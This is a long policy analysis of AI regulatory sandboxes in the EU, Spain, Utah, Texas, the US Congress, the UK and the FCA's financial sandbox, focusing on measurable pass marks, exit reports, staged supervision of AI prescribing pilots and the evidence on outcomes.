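A developer that ignored the rule would breach the plan and could lose its protection from fines. A developer with a score of 93 percent could still face other action, because Article 57(11) preserves the authority's ordinary supervisory powers. The authority could step in if, for instance, most of the errors affected claimants who write in a particular language.

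When the trial ends, the authority compares what happened with the objectives in the plan. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the exit report, which had to record any serious incidents. The accompanying written proof had to state whether the company had completed the project, so someone reading both documents could tell if the trial had ended early.

### Spain's pilot

Spain has taken a group of companies through an entire AI sandbox, under Royal Decree 817/2023, issued in November 2023. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin, and closed on 12 June 2026. That day, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) that there had been 44 applications and that 11 systems had completed the programme. In the announcement, the ministry does not explain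 what happened to the twelfth.

Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and in a third phase the programme verified compliance with the AI Act. This phase comes closest to a measured exit condition, but the ministry published no scores or pass marks with its announcement and did not mention any system that fell short. All 11 systems received diplomas. The pilot is good evidence that small companies will work through the high-risk requirements with an authority's help, but much weaker evidence of what an authority does when a product performs badly.

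The pilot also ended before August 2026, when the Act's sandbox provisions were originally due to take effect. Spain therefore did not test the suspension power in Article 57(11) or the protection from fines in a real case.

The most lasting product of Spain's sandbox may be written guidance. In December 2025 the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines that drew on the sandbox's early experience. They explain the requirements for high-risk systems, and the ministry presents them as a practical reference for companies until the official technical standards are ready. Developers who did not take part in the sandbox can also consult them, for example to learn what accuracy testing should involve.

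Spain's next sandboxes will have a different legal basis, an AI bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026. The bill would let market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities (which approve and monitor notified bodies) open sandboxes in the sectors they supervise. The authorities responsible for policy in the sector and for the fundamental rights concerned would have to take part. AESIA plans to open new calls for participants under this bill.

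### How many sandboxes exist and who can run them

Member states can meet the deadline of 2 August 2027 with their own sandbox or one they share with other countries. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing the deadline was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

Few countries would have met the original deadline. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five other states were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. The count omits one member state. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that still only one sandbox was operating when legislators agreed on the postponement in May 2026. It seems almost certain that this was Spain's, which closed the following month. There may therefore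 be none operating today, unless another country has since opened one or Denmark's scheme counts. The Future of Life Institute already described the Danish scheme as operational in May 2025, and the disagreement over it probably comes down to whether a sandbox has to serve the AI Act specifically.

National legislation is also behind schedule. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) surveyed 21 member states in June 2026 and found a national AI law in force in only four: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Finland expected another bill just for sandboxes. Ten others, including France, Germany and Spain, had proposals that would designate competent authorities and define their powers. A country can still learn from a pilot project before its law is ready. Germany ran one while its implementing law was still a ministerial draft, according to the final report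 from Hesse's Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026).

It is less clear whether authorities will have suitable staff. Article 57(4) requires member states to give them sufficient resources but does not define "sufficient", and Marcelin warns that some will receive more than others. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* that authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". This should be read as informed opinion, not a survey result, because it is based on the team's experience of offering assessment services and the team is developing a tool to help with the problem. But it fits the slow progress on sandboxes and national laws.

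Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The EU and its member states are putting more than €220 million over five years into the Testing and Experimentation Facilities. But Landa-Oregi and colleagues find that demand for AI assessment already exceeds what current practice can deliver, largely because experts have to build a new test environment for each product.

An authority that hires experts must also be able to interpret what they report. Landa-Oregi and colleagues give the example of an object detector with 99 percent accuracy, which may be fine for a security camera with an alarm but unacceptable for a driverless car that has to spot pedestrians. An official who can't make this judgement will struggle to negotiate a pass mark with a company that knows its product far better.

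An authority with few engineers can still use some measured conditions. In the chatbot's stopping rule, caseworkers judge the answers, and the authority only has to draw the sample and count the errors. A robustness test against hidden instructions in uploaded letters, however, would need specialists to design the attacks. An authority with a small team could start with products whose mistakes an experienced professional can recognise, and add more technical tests once it has hired or contracted people to run them.

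Evidence on how well authorities run their sandboxes will arrive slowly. Their first annual reports, which must cover incidents and lessons learned, are not due until one year after a sandbox opens. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will not have to report until August 2028.

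## What participants gain in law and what can be demanded in return

Companies choose whether to enter a regulatory sandbox, so they will accept a required pass mark only if they think the benefits are worth it. Some sandboxes offer little more than advice, while others let companies do things that would otherwise be illegal.

The benefits chatbot example, again with invented numbers, shows how this limits the conditions. Suppose the developer values the guidance and a faster conformity assessment at €100,000 and expects to spend €40,000 of staff time on the trial. If missing the pass mark would delay the launch and cost the developer €150,000, joining pays only if it thinks its chance of missing is below 40 percent. A stricter pass mark raises that chance and keeps more developers out, starting with those whose products are weakest. The authority would then not see the weakest chatbots until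 they reached the market.

A company will accept far more requirements in a sandbox if it has no other lawful way to offer its product. How much a regulator can demand therefore depends as much on the company's legal position outside the sandbox as on the relief the sandbox offers.

| Regime | What a participant gains | Position of a company that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Guidance, and no fines if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith | Can sell after the usual conformity assessment |
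| Utah | A promise not to enforce particular state rules | May have no lawful way to offer the product |
| Texas | A waiver of particular state rules for up to 36 months | Must follow those rules |
| US SANDBOX Act (bill) | A waiver or change of federal rules, two years at a time | Must follow those rules |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | A temporary change to particular rules, under a licence | Must follow those rules |
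| Singapore | Mainly help with testing | Can sell as usual |

### What the EU offers

Article 57(7) requires authorities to advise participants on what they expect and how to meet the AI Act's requirements. This can help a developer that does not know how accurate a benefits chatbot has to be. If the authority agrees in the sandbox plan that 95 percent on a particular test would be good evidence of adequate accuracy, the developer gets a target that the Act does not supply. The developer may therefore want a numerical target as much as the authority does. However, neither a court nor another country's authority has to accept that target.

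The protection from fines has limited value for a small company. Under Article 99 of the Act as adopted in 2024, breaches of most duties for high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. A developer with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks at most €120,000. The Act also does not apply to most testing before a system reaches the market, though the main exception is real-world testing. A developer that tests the chatbot only on past enquiries therefore has few duties to breach, and the protection matters mainly once volunteers start using it.

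Article 57(12) can extend the protection to other laws if the authority responsible for the law actively took part in supervision and gave guidance on compliance. For the developer of a chatbot that opens claimants' records, this may be more valuable than protection under the AI Act, since the most serious breaches of EU data protection law can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The protection covers only fines, so authorities can still order the developer to correct the product, and a claimant who lost a month's rent because of wrong advice can still sue.

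The wording of a pass mark decides whether a developer that misses it risks losing the protection. If the plan reads "the chatbot shall reach 95 percent", a developer whose chatbot scores 93 has arguably failed to observe the plan, and so has a reason to hide the result. The plan can instead limit the trial to volunteers until the chatbot reaches 95 percent. A developer whose chatbot scores 93 then complies with the plan by reporting the score and keeping the trial to volunteers. The protection should depend on whether the developer tests honestly and accepts the consequence, rather than on the score, which it only partly controls.

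The exit report and the written proof can also speed up conformity assessment, but only "to a reasonable extent". The provider of a benefits chatbot would normally assess conformity itself, without a notified body. The documents may be more useful later, if a market surveillance authority examines the chatbot or when the developer tries to sell it to another benefits agency.

Together, these benefits can give a developer enough reason to accept conditions that cost little or that it would have to meet anyway before selling the product. They are probably too small to persuade it to accept a demanding alignment test that the law does not require outside the sandbox, unless the authority pays for the test.

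### What an exit report can say about a missed pass mark

A missed pass mark is a result, so an accurate exit report has to include it. A useful entry for the benefits chatbot might read as follows (the figures are invented):

- The chatbot agreed with an experienced caseworker on 931 of 1,000 unseen enquiries, or 93.1 percent. The pass mark was 95 percent.
- Of the 69 errors, 48 concerned joint tenancies, which made up 120 of the enquiries.
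- The developer then blocked questions about joint tenancies. The new version scored 97.5 percent on 1,000 fresh enquiries, none of which concerned joint tenancies.

The developer made the chatbot safer by having it send joint tenants to a caseworker, but it is no better at answering the remaining questions. The old version had already answered 859 of those 880 enquiries correctly, or 97.6 percent. A reader who saw only the last score would think that the chatbot's answers had improved. An assessor needs to know about the restriction because the result supports only a chatbot that has it.

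The written proof is easier to misuse because it covers activities "successfully carried out", and a developer can successfully carry out a test that its product fails. An authority could truthfully certify that the developer completed a test with 1,000 enquiries, and a buyer might think the chatbot passed. The authority can prevent this by including the score and the pass mark in the proof.

A developer can keep a poor exit report mostly private. The Act lets providers use the documents to demonstrate compliance but does not oblige them to. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board may read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and publication needs the consent of both the provider and the authority. Recital 22 of the November 2026 regulation, which Europalov reproduces, encourages publication so that other companies and authorities can learn from each trial, but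 successful companies have far more reason to consent. The published reports will therefore give too favourable a picture of AI products in sandboxes.

Authorities can correct some of this in their annual reports, which must be public at least in summary. For example, an authority could report that three of eight chatbots missed their pass marks, and why, without naming the developers. It could also agree with each company in the sandbox plan to publish the result, before either side knows it. Some companies would refuse, but those that accepted could not withdraw their consent after a bad score.

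### Utah's agreements

Utah can offer more because it can suspend enforcement of a rule that keeps a product off the market. It does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, which can include terms on restitution to users, fines and cure periods (time to correct a breach before the state acts), according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The state's earlier partners were ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions.

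House Bill 320 of 2026 adds a milder option, the joint interpretation agreement. According to the Better Utah Institute, the company, the state's AI office and the relevant agencies use it to formally clarify how existing law applies to a product. This resembles the guidance in an EU sandbox and suits a company that needs legal certainty rather than an exemption.

The best-documented case of mitigation is Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties had already signed it in October 2025. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The AI checks their prescription records, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then approves a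 renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

Without the agreement, Doctronic would risk prosecution for unlicensed practice. The state's licensing division promised to take no action over the renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms, much as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once promised the lender Upstart in a no-action letter. The promise also covers doctors who rely on the AI when acting as the named prescriber. Data protection law still applies in full, and injured patients keep every legal remedy.

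In return, Doctronic accepted conditions that few companies would accept for guidance alone. It must report every month on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must follow any further safeguards the office prescribes, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. By contrast, an EU authority could not have changed a sandbox plan on its own under the December 2025 draft. The Utah office has already considered using its power, weighing in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records.

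### Staged conditions in two Utah pilots

Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months, can be extended once by up to 12 more, and reduces supervision by doctors in three stages. In March 2026 Utah signed a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a summary of that agreement's terms.

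| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, more than 98 percent agreement |
| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99 percent agreement |
| Doctors review a sample each month | 5 to 10 percent of renewals | A random sample |

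Doctronic's AI can act without a doctor's prior approval after doctors have reviewed 250 patients' cases. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's commentary, gives the threshold as 250 renewals of each drug class, but the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients across all drugs. The list of permitted medicines has 191 entries, so if each patient had one prescription, doctors would review an average of 1.3 cases per medicine. The list sorts the medicines into at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health, so 250 renewals in each would require at least 2,250 reviews.

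The Doctronic agreement contains many numbers but no measurable criterion. It names metrics for each stage, including how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no value that any of them has to reach. The count of 250 limits how many people are exposed before supervision loosens. If the AI disagreed with doctors in 60 of those cases, it would not automatically stay in the first stage, although the office could step in.

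Legion's agreement closes this gap because it sets a metric, test conditions, a pass mark and a consequence, since the company must reach the required agreement rate before supervision is reduced. The first stage requires agreement on more than 98 percent of 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. If a doctor would disagree with the AI in 3 percent of cases in the long run, the AI has about a 13 percent chance of passing this stage. The chance is about 44 percent if the disagreement rate is 2 percent, and about 89 percent if it is 1 percent. The next stage is much harder to pass by luck because it allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2 percent would pass it about once in 200 attempts.

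These figures assume one attempt. If the company may retry with another 250 requests after each failure, a system with a 3 percent disagreement rate has about a one in three chance of passing within three attempts. An agreement with a pass mark should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample after each failure.

Doctronic's own results suggest that 98 percent is a demanding standard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. At that rate, doctors would disagree with the AI in about 22 of 250 cases, while Legion is allowed only four disagreements. In the remaining 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription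 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all the cases where the AI recommended one.

The agreement rate rose from 91 to 97 percent partly because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A fair comparison would also have sent some of the undisputed cases to a second doctor. The rise also reflects how often doctors disagree about when to renew, since the second doctor sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes. Both effects matter when setting a pass mark, and a very careful doctor might fail a 98 percent test marked by another doctor. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah's AI office sensibly expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement among human reviewers. It also expects them to publish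 the benchmark results that led to each change of stage.

A company can also raise its agreement rate by letting the AI approve only the easiest cases. Doctronic's AI referred 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the reviewing doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. The AI office welcomed this caution in a new system. However, an authority setting a pass mark has to consider the agreement and referral rates together, because a system that approves one request in ten can agree with doctors almost perfectly and still save them very little work.

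### Who reviews the results in Utah

The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's decisions worked for Doctronic. The AI office has started an independent review, and in October 2026 the state launched further pilots with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Independent review is an improvement because a company that loses its legal relief after a bad score has a strong reason to score itself generously.

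Doctronic also supplied evidence when it applied, citing a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study, and it covered a different task from renewing prescriptions. It made more sense for the state to begin with full review by doctors than to rely on that score.

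Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, seven months after launch. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the parties had kept the prior review longer than the agreement required. Fierce Healthcare describes the next stage as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires review of every case for the next 1,000 patients. The office's director can amend the company's proposal in writing, so a staged condition stays in force only if the office continues to insist on it.

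That flexibility worries some critics. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. She also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but that does not settle whose carelessness a patient has to prove when no doctor made the decision.

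Doctors on the state's medical licensing board objected on broader grounds. In a letter of April 2026, they argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement and that the state had put patients at risk by not consulting the board, and they called for an immediate suspension (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, and described such agreements as tests of whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The state's reply is convincing only for the first stage. The board's objection becomes much stronger once the AI acts before a doctor has looked at the case, and a pass mark would help to answer it at that point.

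None of the percentages in either agreement measures alignment. Both systems have firm limits. Legion's AI, for example, must hand a patient over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts or if the patient asks for one. The state could test this with simulated patients and count how often the AI fails to hand over. The AI office reports on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside team tried to break Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That was reasonable while doctors approved everything, but there was no agreed number of successful attacks that would have stopped the pilot.

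In October 2026, Utah extended the relief by approving a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An initial prescription requires a diagnosis, so the state is giving up more control than it did for renewals and has good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

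### Texas

Texas created its sandbox through House Bill 149, which it passed in 2025. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the sandbox with advice from a new AI council. Applicants must describe the system, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they will limit any harm. During the trial, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived.

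The state cannot waive House Bill 149's own bans, such as those on AI developed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that breaks one of these bans outside the sandbox normally has 60 days to correct the breach before the attorney general can sue. The sandbox therefore adds little protection against the bill. It is most useful to a company held back by another state rule, such as a licensing requirement.

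Every three months, participants must report performance metrics for their system, describe how they are reducing its risks and pass on feedback from users. The law does not specify the metrics or set thresholds for them. The benefits chatbot's developer could report the chatbot's average response time every quarter and leave out its accuracy, unless the department asked for more. The department can remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to public safety, but no particular result triggers removal.

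Texas thus has regular measurement and a possible consequence, but no numerical threshold linking them. The department could set one when it approves an application, by agreeing with the company on which metrics to report and which results would lead to a review. Companies would have reason to agree if the waiver gave them access to a market.

### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a similar scheme for federal rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run it. A company could apply to have a rule that impedes its AI product waived or modified, and the agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to decide. If the agency did not respond, OSTP could assume the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP. A waiver would last two years, and the company could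 renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and block useful products without making anyone safer. They also expect the trials to provide evidence, since Congress would receive reports on which waivers had worked and could then change the rules for everyone. Cruz presented the bill as a way to keep American companies ahead of China.

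The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, opposes the bill. Its September 2026 report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, argues that the bill would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's terms partly support this view. A political office could overrule the agency that knows the rule best, and an understaffed agency could lose its say by missing a deadline. Ten years is also a long time for an experiment. Supporters can reply that participants would remain liable for harm they caused and would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

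The bill is weakest on what it demands in return for a waiver. A federal waiver could be worth far more than anything an EU authority can offer, so the government could demand a great deal for it. The bill would require applicants to describe risks and safeguards, but not to reach any measured level of safety. Renewal would be a natural point to add that requirement. After two years, a company should have enough data to show whether its product is at least as safe as it would be under the waived rule, and a company without such data would have a weak case for another two years.

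The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the bill by then, the bill lapses and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The British government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025 for much the same reason: some rules assume that a human does the work and so hold back AI even where it could do the job safely. DSIT's call for evidence offered two designs, one run by a central government body and one in which each sector's regulator would run its own trials. It mentioned health care, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing as possible sectors.

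The proposal sets firmer limits than the American bill. It would allow no relief from rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, worker protection or intellectual property. These limits make the scheme easier to defend, but some rules would be hard to classify. For example, a requirement that a qualified person sign a document may protect safety or may be an old formality, and officials would have to decide which before relaxing it.

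The UK also proposes that if a modified rule works well in a trial, the government could adopt it permanently for everyone. A pass mark would be especially useful for that decision, because a permanent change affects people who never agreed to take part in a trial. The Lab could collect the necessary evidence during the trial through the licence conditions and risk thresholds that RPC describes. The Lab cannot use the new powers until the Regulating for Growth Bill becomes law.

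### Choosing the easiest sandbox

If weak applicants can go to the most lenient sandbox, authorities that want to attract companies may lower their own conditions. Doctronic chose to approach Utah with its proposal, but it has also talked to regulators in Arizona and mentions Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programmes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and that he liked the state's interest in data. A company is unlikely to admit that it went where the rules were weakest, so his comments are only mild evidence that companies prefer experienced authorities to lenient ones.

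In the United States, a state that sets lax sandbox requirements mostly puts its own residents at risk, and it can learn from its neighbours' results. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, covers prescription renewals for Utah residents and gives the company no right to renew prescriptions in Arizona. A federal waiver under the SANDBOX Act would not be limited to one state.

The EU is closer to the federal case, because a company that has completed its conformity assessment in one member state can sell in all of them. Recitals 5 and 13 of the November 2026 regulation also aim at mutual recognition of sandbox results. If the benefits chatbot leaves a sandbox in one country with a favourable exit report, authorities elsewhere should take the report into account. The company then has a reason to look for the authority that writes the most favourable reports.

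Mutual recognition does less harm if it covers measurements but not pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose one country sets a pass mark of 90 percent for benefits chatbots and another sets 95. A chatbot that scores 93 percent passes only in the first country, but officials in the second can apply their own pass mark to the same score. This works only if the exit report also describes the test conditions, because a Finnish authority can learn very little about how a chatbot handles long, muddled messages in Finnish from its score on short questions in fluent Spanish.

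The common criteria and templates the regulation calls for should narrow the differences between countries. Under recital 23, the Commission and the Board should also evaluate the sandboxes, and an independent body may carry out the evaluation. The evaluators could compare exit reports with what happened to the products afterwards. If chatbots from one country's sandbox drew far more complaints than their exit reports suggested, other authorities would have good reason to give that sandbox's reports less weight.

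The non-binding Council recommendation of December 2026 will probably do little about competition among AI Act sandboxes because, according to Europalov, the Commission designed the proposal for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, as the Dutch government notes in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), so there is no official estimate of how many companies would use such sandboxes or what they would gain. The principles cover participants' liability, confidentiality and a plan for bringing the product to market after the trial. The Brussels Times's account of the agreement also mentions guidance on collecting and analysing results, but no minimum results that a product should achieve.

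The recommendation could matter more for what authorities can offer, because it provides for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which the AI Act's own sandboxes lack. Article 57(4) also requires authorities to cooperate with those that run other sandboxes. If a national rule requires a caseworker to sign every piece of advice on housing support, a member state could run a sandbox that suspends this rule alongside an AI Act sandbox that supervises the chatbot. The developer would then gain an exemption it could not get by staying out, and the authorities could reasonably make that exemption depend on a pass mark, as Utah did with Legion.

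## What financial sandboxes have shown

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for a decade, and economists have studied what happened to the firms that took part. Much of this evidence comes from the FCA's sandbox in the UK. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, came closer to setting a measurable condition when it gave the lender Upstart legal assurance in return for test results on an AI model.

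### How the FCA admits firms and protects their customers

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five conditions an applicant must meet. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test it and need the sandbox to do so. The FCA gives favourable and unfavourable signs for each condition but sets no thresholds. For example, a firm that already has its own FCA supervisor has a weaker claim to need the sandbox.

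Readiness is the condition closest to a measurable criterion. A firm should have a test plan with "clear objectives, parameters and success criteria", and earlier testing counts in its favour. (Under the EU's selection rules, by contrast, lacking a testing environment is a reason to admit an applicant.) But the success criteria need not concern safety. Many early participants mainly wanted to find out whether anyone would buy their product. A payments app could meet a target of 500 customers even if 20 of them lost money.

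The FCA protects customers mainly by keeping tests small. Most start-ups receive a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the volume of business in their test plan. Every firm also needs an exit plan for ending the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), one firm used its exit plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up.

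Further safeguards depend on the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of the home's market value without interest. The FCA required that firm to hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans.

The FCA usually had a qualified adviser check the financial advice that software generated. In one test, customers received the automated report immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This let the firm test the whole service before anyone relied on it.

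The agency in the benefits chatbot example could do the same, with a caseworker confirming or correcting each answer by the next day. But people may ignore the warning. A claimant who reads that she does not qualify for housing support may never open the caseworker's follow-up.

These checks also show what share of recommendations advisers had to change. The FCA's 2017 report does not give that share or mention a threshold it had to fall below before a firm could drop the checks. To make the share a measurable criterion, the FCA needed only to set such a threshold and specify what would follow from meeting it.

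### Who applied and who got in

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts of its sandbox. According to its 2017 count, it accepted 50, and 41 of those had tested their products or were still testing them. The other nine could not go ahead, some because they failed to secure a partner. In the first cohort, 75 percent of the accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly before launching more widely.

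The FCA (2026) has since responded to a freedom of information request with figures for the whole life of the scheme. They show 55 acceptances for the first two cohorts instead of 50, perhaps because some firms dropped out before the earlier count.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 and 2 (2016–17) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Cohorts 3 to 7 (2017–21) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
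| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The latest acceptance rate may still rise, because the FCA takes applications all year round and may not have decided every case. The number of places has stayed about the same while applications have nearly tripled. In *Theme 4*, a page of FCA performance data, the most common reasons for refusal are that the firm did not need the support (59 percent) and that the product was not genuinely innovative (58 percent). A refusal is therefore usually weak evidence about a product's safety, and acceptance should not be read as a safety rating.

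### Whether the sandbox helps firms raise money

The FCA set up its sandbox partly to help new firms find investors. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, tested whether it had done so. They collected data on investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 for firms in the first five cohorts, and had usable data for 56 firms. The cohorts entered at different times, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later.

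After a firm entered the sandbox, its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by about half, or 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 percent. The amount raised went up by about 15 percent, or $700,000 for an average deal. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox, gave almost the same results.

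The 15 percent figure is less reliable than the change in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, Cornelli and colleagues add 1 to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the estimate depends partly on the unit, and would be smaller in millions of dollars than in thousands. The researchers report similar results from methods designed for data with many zeros.

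A harder problem is that firms do not enter at random. Suppose a start-up finishes its payments app in March, then applies to the sandbox and approaches investors at about the same time, because the FCA and the investors both want to see a working product. The money arrives after entry, so a before-and-after comparison makes the sandbox look like the cause, even if the finished app attracted the investors. Comparing the firm with later entrants does not remove this problem, since their products may not be ready yet. The study found that firms did not raise unusually large sums just before they entered. This rules out some explanations, but not the possibility that firms raised more because their products became ready at about the time of entry.

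Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 fast-growing start-ups from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money in 17 percent of quarters and the others in 13 percent. However, the sandbox firms' rate fell from 20 percent before entry to 16 percent afterwards. After adjusting for age, location, industry and date, they found no significant change in fundraising after entry. They also found none in the firms' assets, liabilities or staff numbers.

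This pattern suggests that the FCA picked, or attracted, firms that were already stronger. But 38 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different statistical methods. An effect on funding is plausible, but the two studies do not establish it.

The FCA knows which firms it rejected but does not publish their names, so it could learn more than outside researchers can. It could draw lots among applicants that meet all five conditions equally well, then follow the winners and losers for several years. That would work only in years when more good firms apply than the FCA can supervise.

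### Why funding says little about harm

Even a proven effect on funding would not show that the sandbox protects customers. A lender that hides its fees may attract more investment than an honest competitor, at least for a while. Survival is also a poor measure of customer protection. Cornelli and colleagues found that about 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, against 60 percent of similar firms. If the FCA had stopped more harmful products during testing, some of those firms would have closed and the sandbox would have looked worse by this measure.

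Neither study measures complaints, customer losses or breaches of the rules. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to assess the effect on consumers. In *When regulation enables innovation* (2026), published ten years after the launch, The Global City praises the sandbox as proof that regulation can be "a powerful engine for innovation", which is a different achievement from protecting consumers.

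The FCA's 2017 report contains some evidence on how customers fared, most of it favourable. One firm's transfers from Britain to South Africa cost 5 to 50 percent less than the best alternative. Customers who used a new savings product saved significantly more than a comparison group. The FCA also reported that all tests had followed its standard safeguards. It gave no figures for refunds, complaints or customers who lost money, so readers cannot weigh the benefits against any harm.

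Small tests, like short safety checks at entry, miss many rare faults, so the cap that protects customers also limits what the regulator can learn. A study of harm would therefore have to follow products after they leave the sandbox and compare their complaints and refunds per 1,000 customers with those at similar firms.

### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart supplies banks with a model for deciding who gets a loan and at what price. The model uses a borrower's education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics. A model can disadvantage a racial group without any data on race, because other data, such as which college a person attended, may be correlated with race. Upstart could not be sure how the law applied to such a model.

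In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, which shielded the company from charges that its lending model broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB (2017) limited the letter to one kind of loan and kept the right to investigate whether Upstart was meeting its terms. The FCA's participants ran small tests, but Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, under a second letter.

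In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional one, which used standard credit data and no machine learning. It ran both on its own applicants. The results after 22 months appear in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*:

- Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower.
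- Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every group by race, ethnicity and sex, and average rates fell by 15 to 17 percent.
- Applicants under 25 were 32 percent more likely to get a loan, and people with middling credit scores (620 to 660) about twice as likely.
- For minority applicants, women and people aged 62 or over, Upstart found no disparities large enough to require further analysis under its compliance plan.

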